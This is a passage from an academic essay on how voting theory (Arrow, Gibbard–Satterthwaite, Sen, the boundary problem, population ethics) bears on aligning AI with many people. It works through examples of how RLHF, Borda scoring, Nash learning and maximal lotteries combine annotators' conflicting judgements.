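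If Chloe tells the robot that dinner is her last choice, dinner falls to 9 points and laundry wins. Ana and Ben can do the same to laundry. But if all three exaggerate, dinner ties at 9 points with the hallway, which is everyone's true third choice. Borda reportedly answered the objection that people could manipulate his rule by saying he had designed it for honest people.

Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that any rule for picking a single winner from people's rankings sometimes rewards misreporting, unless it makes one person a dictator. If people may have any rankings and at least three options can win, there is some situation in which someone gets a better result by misreporting their preferences.

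As with Arrow's theorem, the conditions leave out some important cases. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who rate an AI's response from 0 to 10, each wanting the final score to be as close as possible to their own view. Two think it deserves a 6 and the third a 3. If the system averages their ratings, honest ratings produce a 5, but the third person can lower the score to 4 by reporting a 0. If the system takes the middle rating, the result is 6 either way. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, because the possible scores lie on a line.

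A robot that follows one flatmate chosen at random also gives nobody a reason to lie, though it ignores the other two that day. People may find it harder to manipulate a rule if they don't know how others will vote. But Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on that ignorance, much as engineers avoid relying on secrecy to keep a computer secure.

### Private choices and nosy preferences

Sen proved in 1970 that even the unanimity condition can conflict with individual freedom. Suppose a rule must work for all possible preferences and must never choose an option if everyone prefers another available one. Such a rule cannot also guarantee that at least two people each get to decide a private matter, such as the colour of their own walls. Sen called this guarantee minimal liberalism.

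Sen's original example involved a prudish person, a lewd person and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben share an AI subscription with one licence for uncensored fiction. Ana would prefer that nobody used the licence, but she would rather have it herself than let Ben have it, because she thinks it would be bad for him. Ben would most like Ana to have it, because he thinks she is too prudish. His second choice is to have it himself, and his last is for nobody to use it.

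Whether Ana reads such stories is her business, and she would rather nobody have the licence than have it herself, so "nobody" must rank above "Ana". Ben would rather have the licence than have it go to nobody, and that choice is his, so "Ben" must rank above "nobody". The ranking therefore places "Ben" above "Ana", even though both of them prefer that Ana have the licence.

An AI that let people control their own settings would give the licence to Ben. This would override a preference that Ana and Ben share, but only because each has views about what the other should read. They could still agree to a swap. Overriding their shared preference seems reasonable if it lets people run their own lives, and Sen himself thought the example counted against the unanimity condition.

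### Is the will of the people an artefact of the voting rule?

The political scientist William Riker drew a much more sweeping conclusion from these results in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his followers take Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. For example, the claim that the 23 voters want C depends as much on the Borda rule as on the voters, because other reasonable rules would have chosen A or B from the same ballots. Riker still valued elections because voters can use them to remove officials.

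Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003), in part by arguing that the independence condition gets its appeal from an ambiguity in the word "irrelevant". In the American presidential election of 2000, it made sense to ignore how voters compared George W. Bush and Al Gore with Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't standing. But Arrow's condition also requires a voting rule to ignore how they compared Bush and Gore with Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, when it ranks the two against each other. If voters' opinions of Nader are relevant, a rule that uses them is not defective.

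Mackie also argued that cycles are rare in practice, and later survey evidence supports him. But Riker's argument does not depend entirely on cycles, because reasonable rules can disagree even when the majority's preferences are consistent. On the first Saturday, dinner was the Condorcet winner, but it only tied with laundry under the Borda rule, with four points each, because Chloe put it last.

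I think a group's will is sometimes definite and sometimes not. All three flatmates preferred laundry to the hallway, so any rule that respects unanimity will rank laundry higher. But whether they collectively preferred dinner to laundry has no answer until they choose a rule. Without one, an AI could justifiably claim that the household preferred laundry to the hallway, but not that it preferred dinner to laundry.

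### Do the theorems rule out alignment through human feedback?

Many AI companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's and Sen's theorems to this method and concluded that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He recommended that developers disclose their voting rules and build AI systems aligned with particular groups of users.

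Mishra inferred from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can train an AI while treating everyone who gives feedback equally. This is true only in the sense that there are several such rules, including Borda, instant runoff and Ranked Pairs. They treat voters equally because the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. These rules violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, and RLHF seems to as well. Halpern and colleagues show that under idealised conditions the usual form of RLHF ranks answers exactly as Borda would, so it needs no dictator.

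One of Mishra's examples also contains an error. In it, 30% of people rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, while 45% rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Mishra says that majority rule selects response 2, but 55% prefer response 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. This is a Condorcet cycle, so no response wins.

The argument from Sen's theorem has a similar problem. Mishra imagines two people judging three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that its agenda is too complicated for either label. One person ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". The other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra argues that respecting their private preferences puts "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last, and that this conflicts with unanimity. But the two agree only that "complicated" is better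 than "fascist", and the ranking is consistent with that. The contradiction would arise if the second person's order were "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated".

Sen's theorem is still correct, and a better example would illustrate it. But Mishra's claim that RLHF can respect the private preferences of at most one person follows from the theorem only if the system must also satisfy unanimity for every possible set of preferences. A developer can drop that requirement and let each user decide how the AI speaks to them. Mishra's argument still shows that developers have to choose between rules with different faults, which is a good reason for them to disclose which one they use.

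Conitzer and colleagues see the same theorems as a reason to choose the rule deliberately. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers to each prompt, an explicit voting rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains the AI on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer. The developer then simulates a representative population and combines its predicted ratings. They also consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree, but worry that this could divide people unnecessarily and that the systems might conflict.

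They suggest judging voting rules by conditions that suit the task. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, and the option ranked first by the most people wins. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. A chatbot can easily produce two nearly identical answers, so a rule for choosing between answers shouldn't be sensitive to such duplicates. This requirement is much weaker than Arrow's independence condition, and some voting rules satisfy it.

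Later work mostly treats the theorems as a guide to trade-offs. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) does so for an AI that learns from a sample of people and issues. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that the classical results typically concern the worst case, regardless of which preferences people actually have, so they may rule out methods that work well on realistic data. But An and Du add that these methods can fail badly when the data change or people start to act strategically.

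*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a family of methods that maximise people's total utility while limiting the harm to any individual or group. The researchers tried them on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out these methods, because they use utilities and not just rankings. But they assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, and they still need a common scale for different people's utilities. Someone must also decide how much harm to a few is acceptable in return for a higher total, and that decision may change how the AI behaves.

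## Who counts as humanity, and for how much?

Every aggregation rule starts from a list of people whose views it combines. The flatmates' list was easy to draw up because three people had paid for the robot. For an AI meant to serve humanity, somebody has to decide who goes on the list, and that decision can change the outcome as much as the choice of voting rule.

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that before any such procedure can run, designers must decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

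A self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers gives standing only to them. Faster driving saves them time, but everyone shares the pollution. Baum cites a finding that an autonomous car's energy efficiency per mile can vary by 13% depending on its programming.

How a car measures preferences matters even when it has only one passenger. Suppose she drives fast but says, when asked, that people should drive slowly for the sake of the environment. The car will speed if it learns from her driving and go slowly if it uses a questionnaire, and there is some case for treating either result as her real view. Baum also mentions a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The estimated rates ran from −6%, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means giving the future no value at all. Much of the variation seems to come from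 differences in how researchers measured the rate.

As for aggregation, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, so a vocal minority taught it to be obscene.

Baum argues that designers can't leave these three questions to the AI, because the answers determine how the AI would work anything out. Designers would therefore still have to make moral decisions, though some may like the idea of following society's views because it seems to spare them from doing so.

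### Who votes on who may vote?

Holding a vote on who has standing requires first deciding who can vote. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, which began in the United States and elsewhere when men voted for it.

Suppose a building has 60 adult and 40 teenage residents. Of the adults, 40 oppose letting teenagers vote and 20 support it, while all the teenagers support it. If only adults can vote on the question, the teenagers stay out. If the teenagers can vote on it too, they win by 60 to 40. Each electorate votes to keep itself as it is, so neither result shows who should have been voting.

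Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, describe one version of it as a regress. If a decision is democratic only when a democratic vote has chosen its voters, then another democratic vote must have chosen the voters in that vote, and so on without end. Nobody can hold infinitely many votes, so no decision would ever be democratic. They answer that a decision can be democratic even if its voters weren't chosen democratically. For example, if a departing monarch decrees that everyone shall have an equal say, and the people then deliberate and vote, their decision is democratic.

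That seems right, but it doesn't settle whom the monarch should include. An AI developer is in the same position and has to justify its choice with an argument rather than a vote.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argues that people should have a say in whatever affects their interests, and compares this with giving a say only to those whom a law binds. A national fishing quota binds only the country's own fishermen, but it affects foreign ones too. The principle can't cover only the people a decision affects, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. If a council is voting on a new airport, the people under the proposed flight path will hear the planes only if it votes yes.

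Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore includes everyone who "probably will be affected by any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". In practice this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Goodin thinks including people with nothing at stake does no harm, since they will vote at random. But this assumes that people vote only on their own interests. Ana, who had firm opinions about what Ben should read, wouldn't have voted at random on his fiction licence.

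Others would include only those subject to a law. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating that rule as part of the broader principle about affected interests. Under either principle, a very powerful AI would presumably have to answer to everyone alive, and perhaps to others.

### Children, the unborn, the dead, animals and digital minds

About a quarter of living people are under 15. Baum points out that leaving them out could bias an AI, for example because young people tend to be more accepting of gay people. Adults could vote on their behalf. Goodin thinks this works fairly well for children, because parents know them and usually want them to do well, though he suspects grandparents would be more impartial.

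In *Defining the demos*, Saunders (2012) objects to the whole approach. He argues that democracy is about the agency of the people, so only agents can have a vote, and some beings with interests are not agents. On this view, a newborn's interests can limit what voters are allowed to do, but they don't entitle the newborn to a vote.

Goodin reaches a similar conclusion about people in the distant future. If you and each of your descendants have two children, you will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin gives the figure as 256). You can hardly feel a special responsibility for each of them, and each will have about a thousand other ancestors with the same responsibility. Goodin would protect them by limiting what today's majorities may do, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future to complain when a government ignores those limits.

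The dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one. We carry out their wills and keep promises to them, so we already treat some of their wishes as binding. People disagree about whether the dead still have interests that anyone can affect. If an AI gave each of them the same vote as a living person, it would be guided mostly by people who had never heard of vaccines or computers, and it could only guess what most of them had wanted.

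Animals can't answer a survey, but an AI could learn what they value by observing their behaviour or scanning their brains. Robots already manage livestock on some farms. Baum worries that a robot that learned its values only from farm managers might treat the animals worse than a sympathetic farmhand would. If it also learned from the animals, it might find kinder methods or conclude that it should let them go. Giving every animal one vote would give control to the most numerous species. Giving animals less weight because they are less intelligent would avoid that, but the same reasoning would give humans less weight than a more intelligent AI.

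AI systems might also have a claim to be counted. In a collection of papers, *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that neither of the two principles excludes AIs as such. To be included, an AI would have to be an agent and a being whose treatment matters for its own sake, and they think it is uncertain whether any AI will ever be both.

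If some AIs did qualify, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered everyone else. Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude them just to avoid being outvoted, and compares this to white South Africans denying the vote to the black majority. People could avoid this dilemma by never building AIs that would deserve standing, but that might mean giving up some of the most useful ones. People could also try to change the electorate, and Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* mentions fertility policy and genocide as ways to do so.

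### When the choice decides who will exist

An AI's decisions may also determine how many people will ever live. In the same collection, Gustaf Arrhenius imagines that every future person has a guardian angel who votes in their interests. He finds that some versions of the principle about affected interests then lead to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing.

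Suppose that people get votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, and that possible people have a stake in coming into existence. If a policy would reduce the wellbeing of 8 billion living people by 5 units each, and create 50 billion people whose lives were worth 1 unit each, the possible people would outvote the living by 50 billion votes to 40 billion.

Most people would reject that policy, but a principle that avoids such results without causing others just as bad is hard to find. Suppose 10 billion people are at well-being level 10, where any life above 0 is worth living. Raising them all to 11 and adding another 10 billion people at level 1 seems to be an improvement, since the original people gain and the new ones have lives worth living. Moving all 20 billion to level 7 then seems better again, because the average rises from 6 to 7 and everyone is equally well off. Repeating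 these two steps with suitable numbers leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which hardly anyone thinks is better than the original 10 billion.

These three judgements form a circle. An objective function gives every outcome a number, and numbers can't be ordered in a circle, so an AI with one must violate at least one of the judgements. Arrhenius has proved several theorems of this kind from weaker assumptions. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2018) uses these theorems to argue that an AI should not have a single, certain objective function. He proposes uncertain objectives instead, such as a set of possible rankings with a probability attached to each.

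The principles still conflict when the AI is uncertain which of them is false. If *n* principles can't all be true together, every ranking violates at least one of them, so the probabilities of violating each principle must add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be 1/*n* or more. For the three judgements above, that means at least a third.

Some philosophers respond by giving up one of the judgements. Total utilitarians, for example, accept that the enormous population is better. The theorems show that every objective function has some implication that most people dislike, but some of these implications may be much easier to accept than others. The theorems also don't mean that we should stop looking for the right principle. Victor Moberger argues that they support neither scepticism about morality nor the view that there are no moral facts.

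A more serious problem is that an uncertain AI still has to act. If it acts only when all its rankings agree, it will often do nothing. If it converts the rankings to numbers and averages them, the average is an objective function, so the theorems apply to it too. Uncertainty seems most useful if it makes the AI ask people before doing anything drastic, though those people will have the same conflicting intuitions.

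In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish combining moral considerations from combining different people's views. Eckersley's problem concerns moral considerations, so it would arise even for an AI with only one principal, if that person cared about future generations.

### Moral status or bargaining power?

Proposals to align AI with humanity usually give standing to every living human and nobody else. There are two quite different arguments for this choice.

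The first is about moral status. Every person's life and opinions matter, so it would be wrong to leave anyone out. This explains why a newborn and a subsistence farmer count as much as a president. But it is hard to find a basis for moral status that all living humans have and nothing else does. If the basis is the ability to suffer, pigs have it too. If it is the ability to reason about what to do, newborns lack it and some future AIs may have it. One could say that being human is enough, but would then have to explain why species matters when race and sex don't.

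The second argument is about bargaining power. People who want AI to follow their own values might race to build it first and impose those values on everyone else. To avoid this, they need an agreement that includes those who could otherwise build the AI or stop others from building it. Cows can't do either, so the agreement doesn't need to include them, and anyone who cares about cows can use her own share of influence to protect them. An equal share for every living human is a natural place to settle, because it is simple and stands out from the alternatives. If animal lovers demand votes for animals, other people may demand votes for their ancestors, and the agreement could fail.

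This argument explains why cows are left out, but it doesn't justify equal shares for humans. The head of a large AI company can do far more to obstruct an agreement than a subsistence farmer can, and a newborn can't obstruct anything, so an actual bargain would probably give powerful people more. Defenders of equal shares answer that a simple rule is easier to check, and that haggling over shares would restart the race. They may be right about the danger, but it is hard to think of any negotiation that gave everyone in the world equal weight. By the same reasoning, an AI that became powerful enough to bargain would also get a share, even if it felt nothing.

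The two arguments lead to different results for animals. If 5% of people care strongly about farm animals, the bargaining argument protects the animals only as far as that 5% can bargain for them. To someone who thinks animals have moral status, this is like letting the abolition of slavery depend on how many votes the abolitionists have. A compromise is to start with living humans and let them admit others later. This avoids an irreversible decision now, but animals would depend on human voters to admit them, as women once depended on men for the right to vote.

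### Equal weights need a common scale

Suppose everyone agrees on who counts and that each person should have equal weight. An AI that has to add up people's utilities still can't determine what to do, because the weights in Harsanyi's sum are meaningless unless the utilities are measured on a common scale.

Ann and Ben, two neighbours of the flatmates, have to choose between x, y and z.

| | x | y | z |
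|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Sum with Ann's numbers doubled | 2 | 1.7 | 1 |

In the first sum, y has the highest total. If we double Ann's numbers, x wins, and if we double Ben's instead, z wins by 2 to 1.6. We can't tell from Ann's choices which scale is right, because she would make the same choices on any scale.

Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, suggested that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak one held by 60%. Baum observes that this requires comparing the strength of different people's views. Some people also refuse to trade off certain values at all. If one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another thinks nobody may ever restrict driving, an AI could measure two opposing views as infinitely strong. It could cap the strength of any view, but this would misrepresent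 what both people believe.

One proposed scale is range normalisation, which gives everyone's best option a 1 and everyone's worst a 0. Ann's and Ben's numbers already have this form, so y wins. Suppose we add an option w that nobody would choose, worth −1 to Ann on her old scale and 0 to Ben. Ann's numbers for x, y, z and w become 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The sums are now 1, 1.3, 1.5 and 0, so z wins just because the list includes something terrible for Ann. We could measure the range over every conceivable outcome instead, but that would shrink the everyday preferences of someone who dreads hell above all else to almost nothing. Range normalisation also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If Ann is choosing between life and death and Ben between two shades of paint, their gaps between best and worst count equally.

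Another proposal is to give everyone's numbers the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread around their average. For Ann and Ben this changes almost nothing, and y still wins. But suppose there are a hundred options, and Ann wants just one and doesn't care about the rest, while Ben likes fifty and dislikes the other fifty equally. With equal variance, the gap between Ann's favorite and the rest counts about five times as much as the gap between the options Ben likes and those he dislikes. This may be reasonable if the aim is to give people equal influence, because Ann has only one thing to ask for, but it is less reasonable if the aim is to measure how much they care. The result also depends on how we count the options, so listing several near-copies of one option can change everyone's weight.

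The third approach is to compare people's needs. If x is medicine for Ann and z is a concert ticket for Ben, most people would give Ann's gain more weight, whatever numbers the two of them reported. This fits how doctors and welfare offices make decisions. But it relies on a view of what is good for people that they may not share. If a woman skips meals to save for a pilgrimage, the AI would still give her meals more weight than her pilgrimage. Whoever drew up the list of needs would overrule her judgement about her own life, even though the AI was supposed to learn what to value from people like her.

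## How do current training methods combine conflicting judgements?

People disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, so RLHF has to combine their judgements, even if nobody designed it as a voting rule. Developers who use RLHF rarely try to measure anyone's utility.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should I lend my brother £2,000?", and it can give three answers. Answer A advises against lending the money, answer B advises lending it with a written agreement, and answer C advises lending it without one.

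RLHF starts by collecting comparisons. Annotators, the people who judge answers for the developer, each see two answers and choose the one they prefer. Suppose the advice in answer A is never to lend money to relatives, in B to lend it with an agreement, and in C to lend it without one. 60% of the annotators oppose such loans but think one with an agreement is better than one without, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% favour the loan and rank them B, C, A.

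The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring y to z depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

The model predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores, and predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible.

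Finally, reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by e^(s × r(y)), where r(y) is the answer's score and s is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

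The disagreement disappears when the developer fits the reward model, because the formula gives each answer the same score for every annotator. If 60% of annotators choose A over B, the model treats the other 40% of choices as noise, as if A were slightly better for everyone and some people had picked the worse answer by chance. That is reasonable if annotators are judging which of two translations is more accurate. But the 40% who want the loan chose differently because they disagree with the others about families and money, not because they made a mistake.

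### The voting rule inside the reward model

Idealised RLHF ranks answers in the same order as the Borda rule because of how developers fit the reward model. The result requires that the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, and that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments, and Anand Siththaranjan and co-authors later restated the result for RLHF.

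If the fitted scores predict too few wins for an answer, raising its score improves the fit, and if they predict too many, lowering it does. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate against a randomly drawn rival therefore equals its actual win rate. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank the answers by their actual win rates, which is the Borda order.

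Here are the figures for the loan, if annotators compare every pair equally often.

| | A (no loan) | B (loan with agreement) | C (loan without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer it to A | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share who prefer it to B | 0.6 | – | 0 |
| Share who prefer it to C | 0.6 | 1 | – |
| Borda total | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Best-fitting score | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to each of its rivals. The fitted scores predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, when everyone does. These errors offset each other, so B's predicted wins add up to 1.4, the same as its actual wins.

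If the chatbot had never produced C, A would have won by 0.6 to 0.4. Including C changes the winner, even though every annotator thinks B is better than C. A defender of the Borda rule could reply, much as Mackie did about Nader, that opinions of C are relevant. The 40% place C between B and A, which suggests that they strongly dislike A, and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers, while its critics say that it favours bland ones. I think B may well be the better advice, but people's opinions of A and B would have been the same without C.

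Training can turn a narrow lead into near certainty. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give each answer. With s = 1, it ends up giving B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With s = 10, it gives B 95% of the time and C almost never.

The outcome also depends on seemingly routine data handling. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers record only which answer in each pair got more votes, and discard the size of the majority as noise. A reward model fitted to those labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. A wins both of its contests, so a chatbot trained this way would advise against the loan. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a Condorcet cycle to show that the answer RLHF favours also depends on which comparisons are in the data.

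### Near-copies and ignored unanimity

Near-copies can change the result here too, as they did in the restaurant vote. Suppose 70% of annotators, rather than 60%, oppose the loan. A then beats B by 1.4 to 1.3. If the chatbot now produces C in two almost identical wordings, annotators will judge both as they judged C, and B will win by 2.3 to 2.1. Nobody has changed their mind, but B gains because it has one more opponent that it always beats.

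Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and co-authors, which weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. The two wordings of C would then share the weight of one answer, and A would win again. The remedy requires people's preferences to change only gradually as answers change. Someone must also decide how to measure similarity between answers. "Lend it without an agreement" and "give it to him as a present" could count as the same advice or as opposite advice, depending on the measure.

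In practice, a reward model also has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it can't set each answer's score independently. It calculates all its scores from features of the text with a single set of parameters. Luise Ge and co-authors proved that this can violate the unanimity condition. For some sets of answers and annotators, the best-fitting reward model scores one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the other. Their proof covers scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, and applies to a broad family of fitting methods that includes Bradley–Terry. Later work extended it to more flexible models.

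For example, suppose a very crude reward model looks only at an answer's length. Everyone prefers a 300-word answer about the loan to a 200-word one that leaves out the risk of never being repaid. In most other comparisons, though, people prefer the shorter answer. The best rule available to this reward model is "shorter is better", which gets the unanimous case wrong. Real reward models use far more features, so they won't fail in such an obvious way. The theorem shows that failures are possible, but not how often they happen.

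### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfect reward model couldn't always find the answer with the highest average utility, because comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. A has the higher average utility, 0.2 compared with 0.08, but B would win most comparisons because 80% of users prefer it.

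Assume also that people choose more consistently when more is at stake, so that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

P(person prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(y) − u(z)))

Here u is that person's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how decisively people choose. With β = 5, the users who need A choose it 99% of the time, while the others choose B only 62% of the time. Overall, choices split about evenly between A and B.

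On average, A is worth 0.20 and B is worth 0.08. The comparisons would look the same if we swapped the labels, so a developer with one comparison from each person couldn't tell which answer is two and a half times as valuable. Choosing at random would find A half the time, but if there were a hundred answers like B, it would almost always miss A.

The problem comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula. If the chance of choosing an answer rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, we could calculate average utilities exactly from vote shares. Because the curve flattens, someone with ten times as much at stake has much less than ten times the influence on the totals.

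Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much a training method can lose in this way. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get half the average utility they could have had. They proved the following bounds for an unlimited number of comparisons, with approximations that hold for large β.

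| | No limit on how far training can change the model | Model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most on the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The best possible bound is exactly (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β), which is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. A method can therefore lose more when people choose more decisively. This is because someone who always picks the better answer doesn't reveal how much better it is, whereas hesitating would show that the two answers are worth about the same to them.

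The exponential loss in RLHF arises when annotators mostly compare answers that the starting model almost never gives. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve one such answer, c. The reward model fits these comparisons well but fits the rare ones between a and b poorly. It scores b above a because a tiny minority loves b, though nearly everyone else finds it worthless. Training can't shift the chatbot to c without moving it too far from its starting point, so it shifts the chatbot to b, even though a would have been much better on average. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be this large when annotators compare answers drawn from the starting model.

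These are worst cases, and the losses in practice may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the results with ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28. Their own method, which can serve different coffees to different groups, reduced this to 1.08. That is encouraging, but the comparisons were simulated, and choosing between four coffees is much simpler than choosing what to say about a family loan.

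### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot without using scores. The goal is a chatbot whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other chatbot. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, because such a chatbot is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a chatbot and the one with the more popular answer wins.

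For a single question, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is a maximal lottery. In the loan case, it therefore gives A, the Condorcet winner, every time. If the majority preferences form a cycle, each answer's probability depends on the sizes of the majorities.

The 23 voters from the earlier example had such a cycle. They preferred A to B by 12 votes to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. With these probabilities, the average margin between the lottery and any single option is zero. For example, B loses to A by one vote and C beats A by seven, but the lottery picks B seven times as often as C. The lottery is least likely to choose C, even though C is the Borda winner and an idealised RLHF would therefore rank it first.

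Exact copies of an option don't affect the lottery because they only share the original's probability, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change it. The lottery has the lowest possible distortion when developers have one comparison from each person. Using it means accepting the value judgement that an option should win if it beats every other option by majority. In the loan example, this gives the 40% their last choice every time, whereas RLHF would have given everyone their first or second. If the 60% hardly cared, but all the annotators always chose the option they ranked higher, B could be far better on average and Nash learning would still choose A. The distortion guarantee is reassuring only to the extent that people with weak preferences choose less consistently.

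Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found another weakness of the lottery, its sensitivity to who takes part. In one of their examples, English speakers have a Condorcet winner and Spanish speakers have a cycle, and a slight change in the proportions of the two groups shifts the lottery. They also applied the method to votes from LMArena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models. When they pooled all the votes, it chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse with users writing in some languages. They then chose the lottery that would do as well as possible with the least satisfied of four language groups, which spread the probability over four models. This version makes a different value choice, because it gives up some average popularity to protect the group that does worst.

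How much the lottery matters in practice depends on how often majorities have no clear favourite. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if annotators' rankings are random, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. But people's rankings aren't random, and a cycle among bad answers would do no harm.

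Data from real votes are mixed. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free website for ranked voting. Some of the remaining polls may have had ties rather than cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) found cycles in up to 6.7% of samples when AI models judged answers in place of people. It treats these cycles as random errors by the judges and removes them, which would be a mistake if they came from real disagreement between people. None of these figures measures how often people's judgements of a chatbot's answers form cycles, so it is hard to say how much developers would gain from a method that handles cycles.

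### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also keep several reward models instead of merging everyone's judgements into one. Halpern and colleagues describe one such method from their earlier work. It finds a small set of weighted reward models such that, for any two answers, the weighted share of models that prefer one answer matches the share of people who prefer it. The method doesn't require sorting annotators into groups first.

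For the loan, the result would be two reward models. One has a weight of 60% and ranks the answers A, B, C, and the other has a weight of 40% and ranks them B, C, A. No other combination of rankings fits the three vote shares. In harder cases several combinations may fit, so the reward models needn't correspond to real groups of people.

The developer still has to decide how to use the set. The chatbot could show both pieces of advice, try to write a compromise, or let users pick the outlook closest to their own. It could also choose a reward model at random, so that 60% of users who ask about a loan get A and 40% get B. This divides influence in proportion to the size of each group, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a training method with a similar aim. Random choice always gives a minority some influence, but some users on each side of the lending question will get the advice they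 disagree with.

Showing more than one answer may often be feasible, because people who disagree about the best answer may still agree that several are good enough. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) studied 107 prompts for which three annotators each judged the responses. For 79.4% of the prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two annotators, and for 19.6% exactly one was. Counting only the top response to each prompt, as a single-winner rule does, also produced a different overall ranking from counting every response that a majority accepted. Three annotators per prompt is very few, so these results only suggest that such agreement is common.

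Another approach is to ask each person for more than one comparison. Suppose annotators split evenly between two answers. They may all be indifferent and choosing at random, or half may strongly prefer the first answer and half the second. With one comparison per person, these cases look the same. If each person makes two similar comparisons, indifferent annotators will contradict themselves about half the time, while those with strong preferences almost never will.

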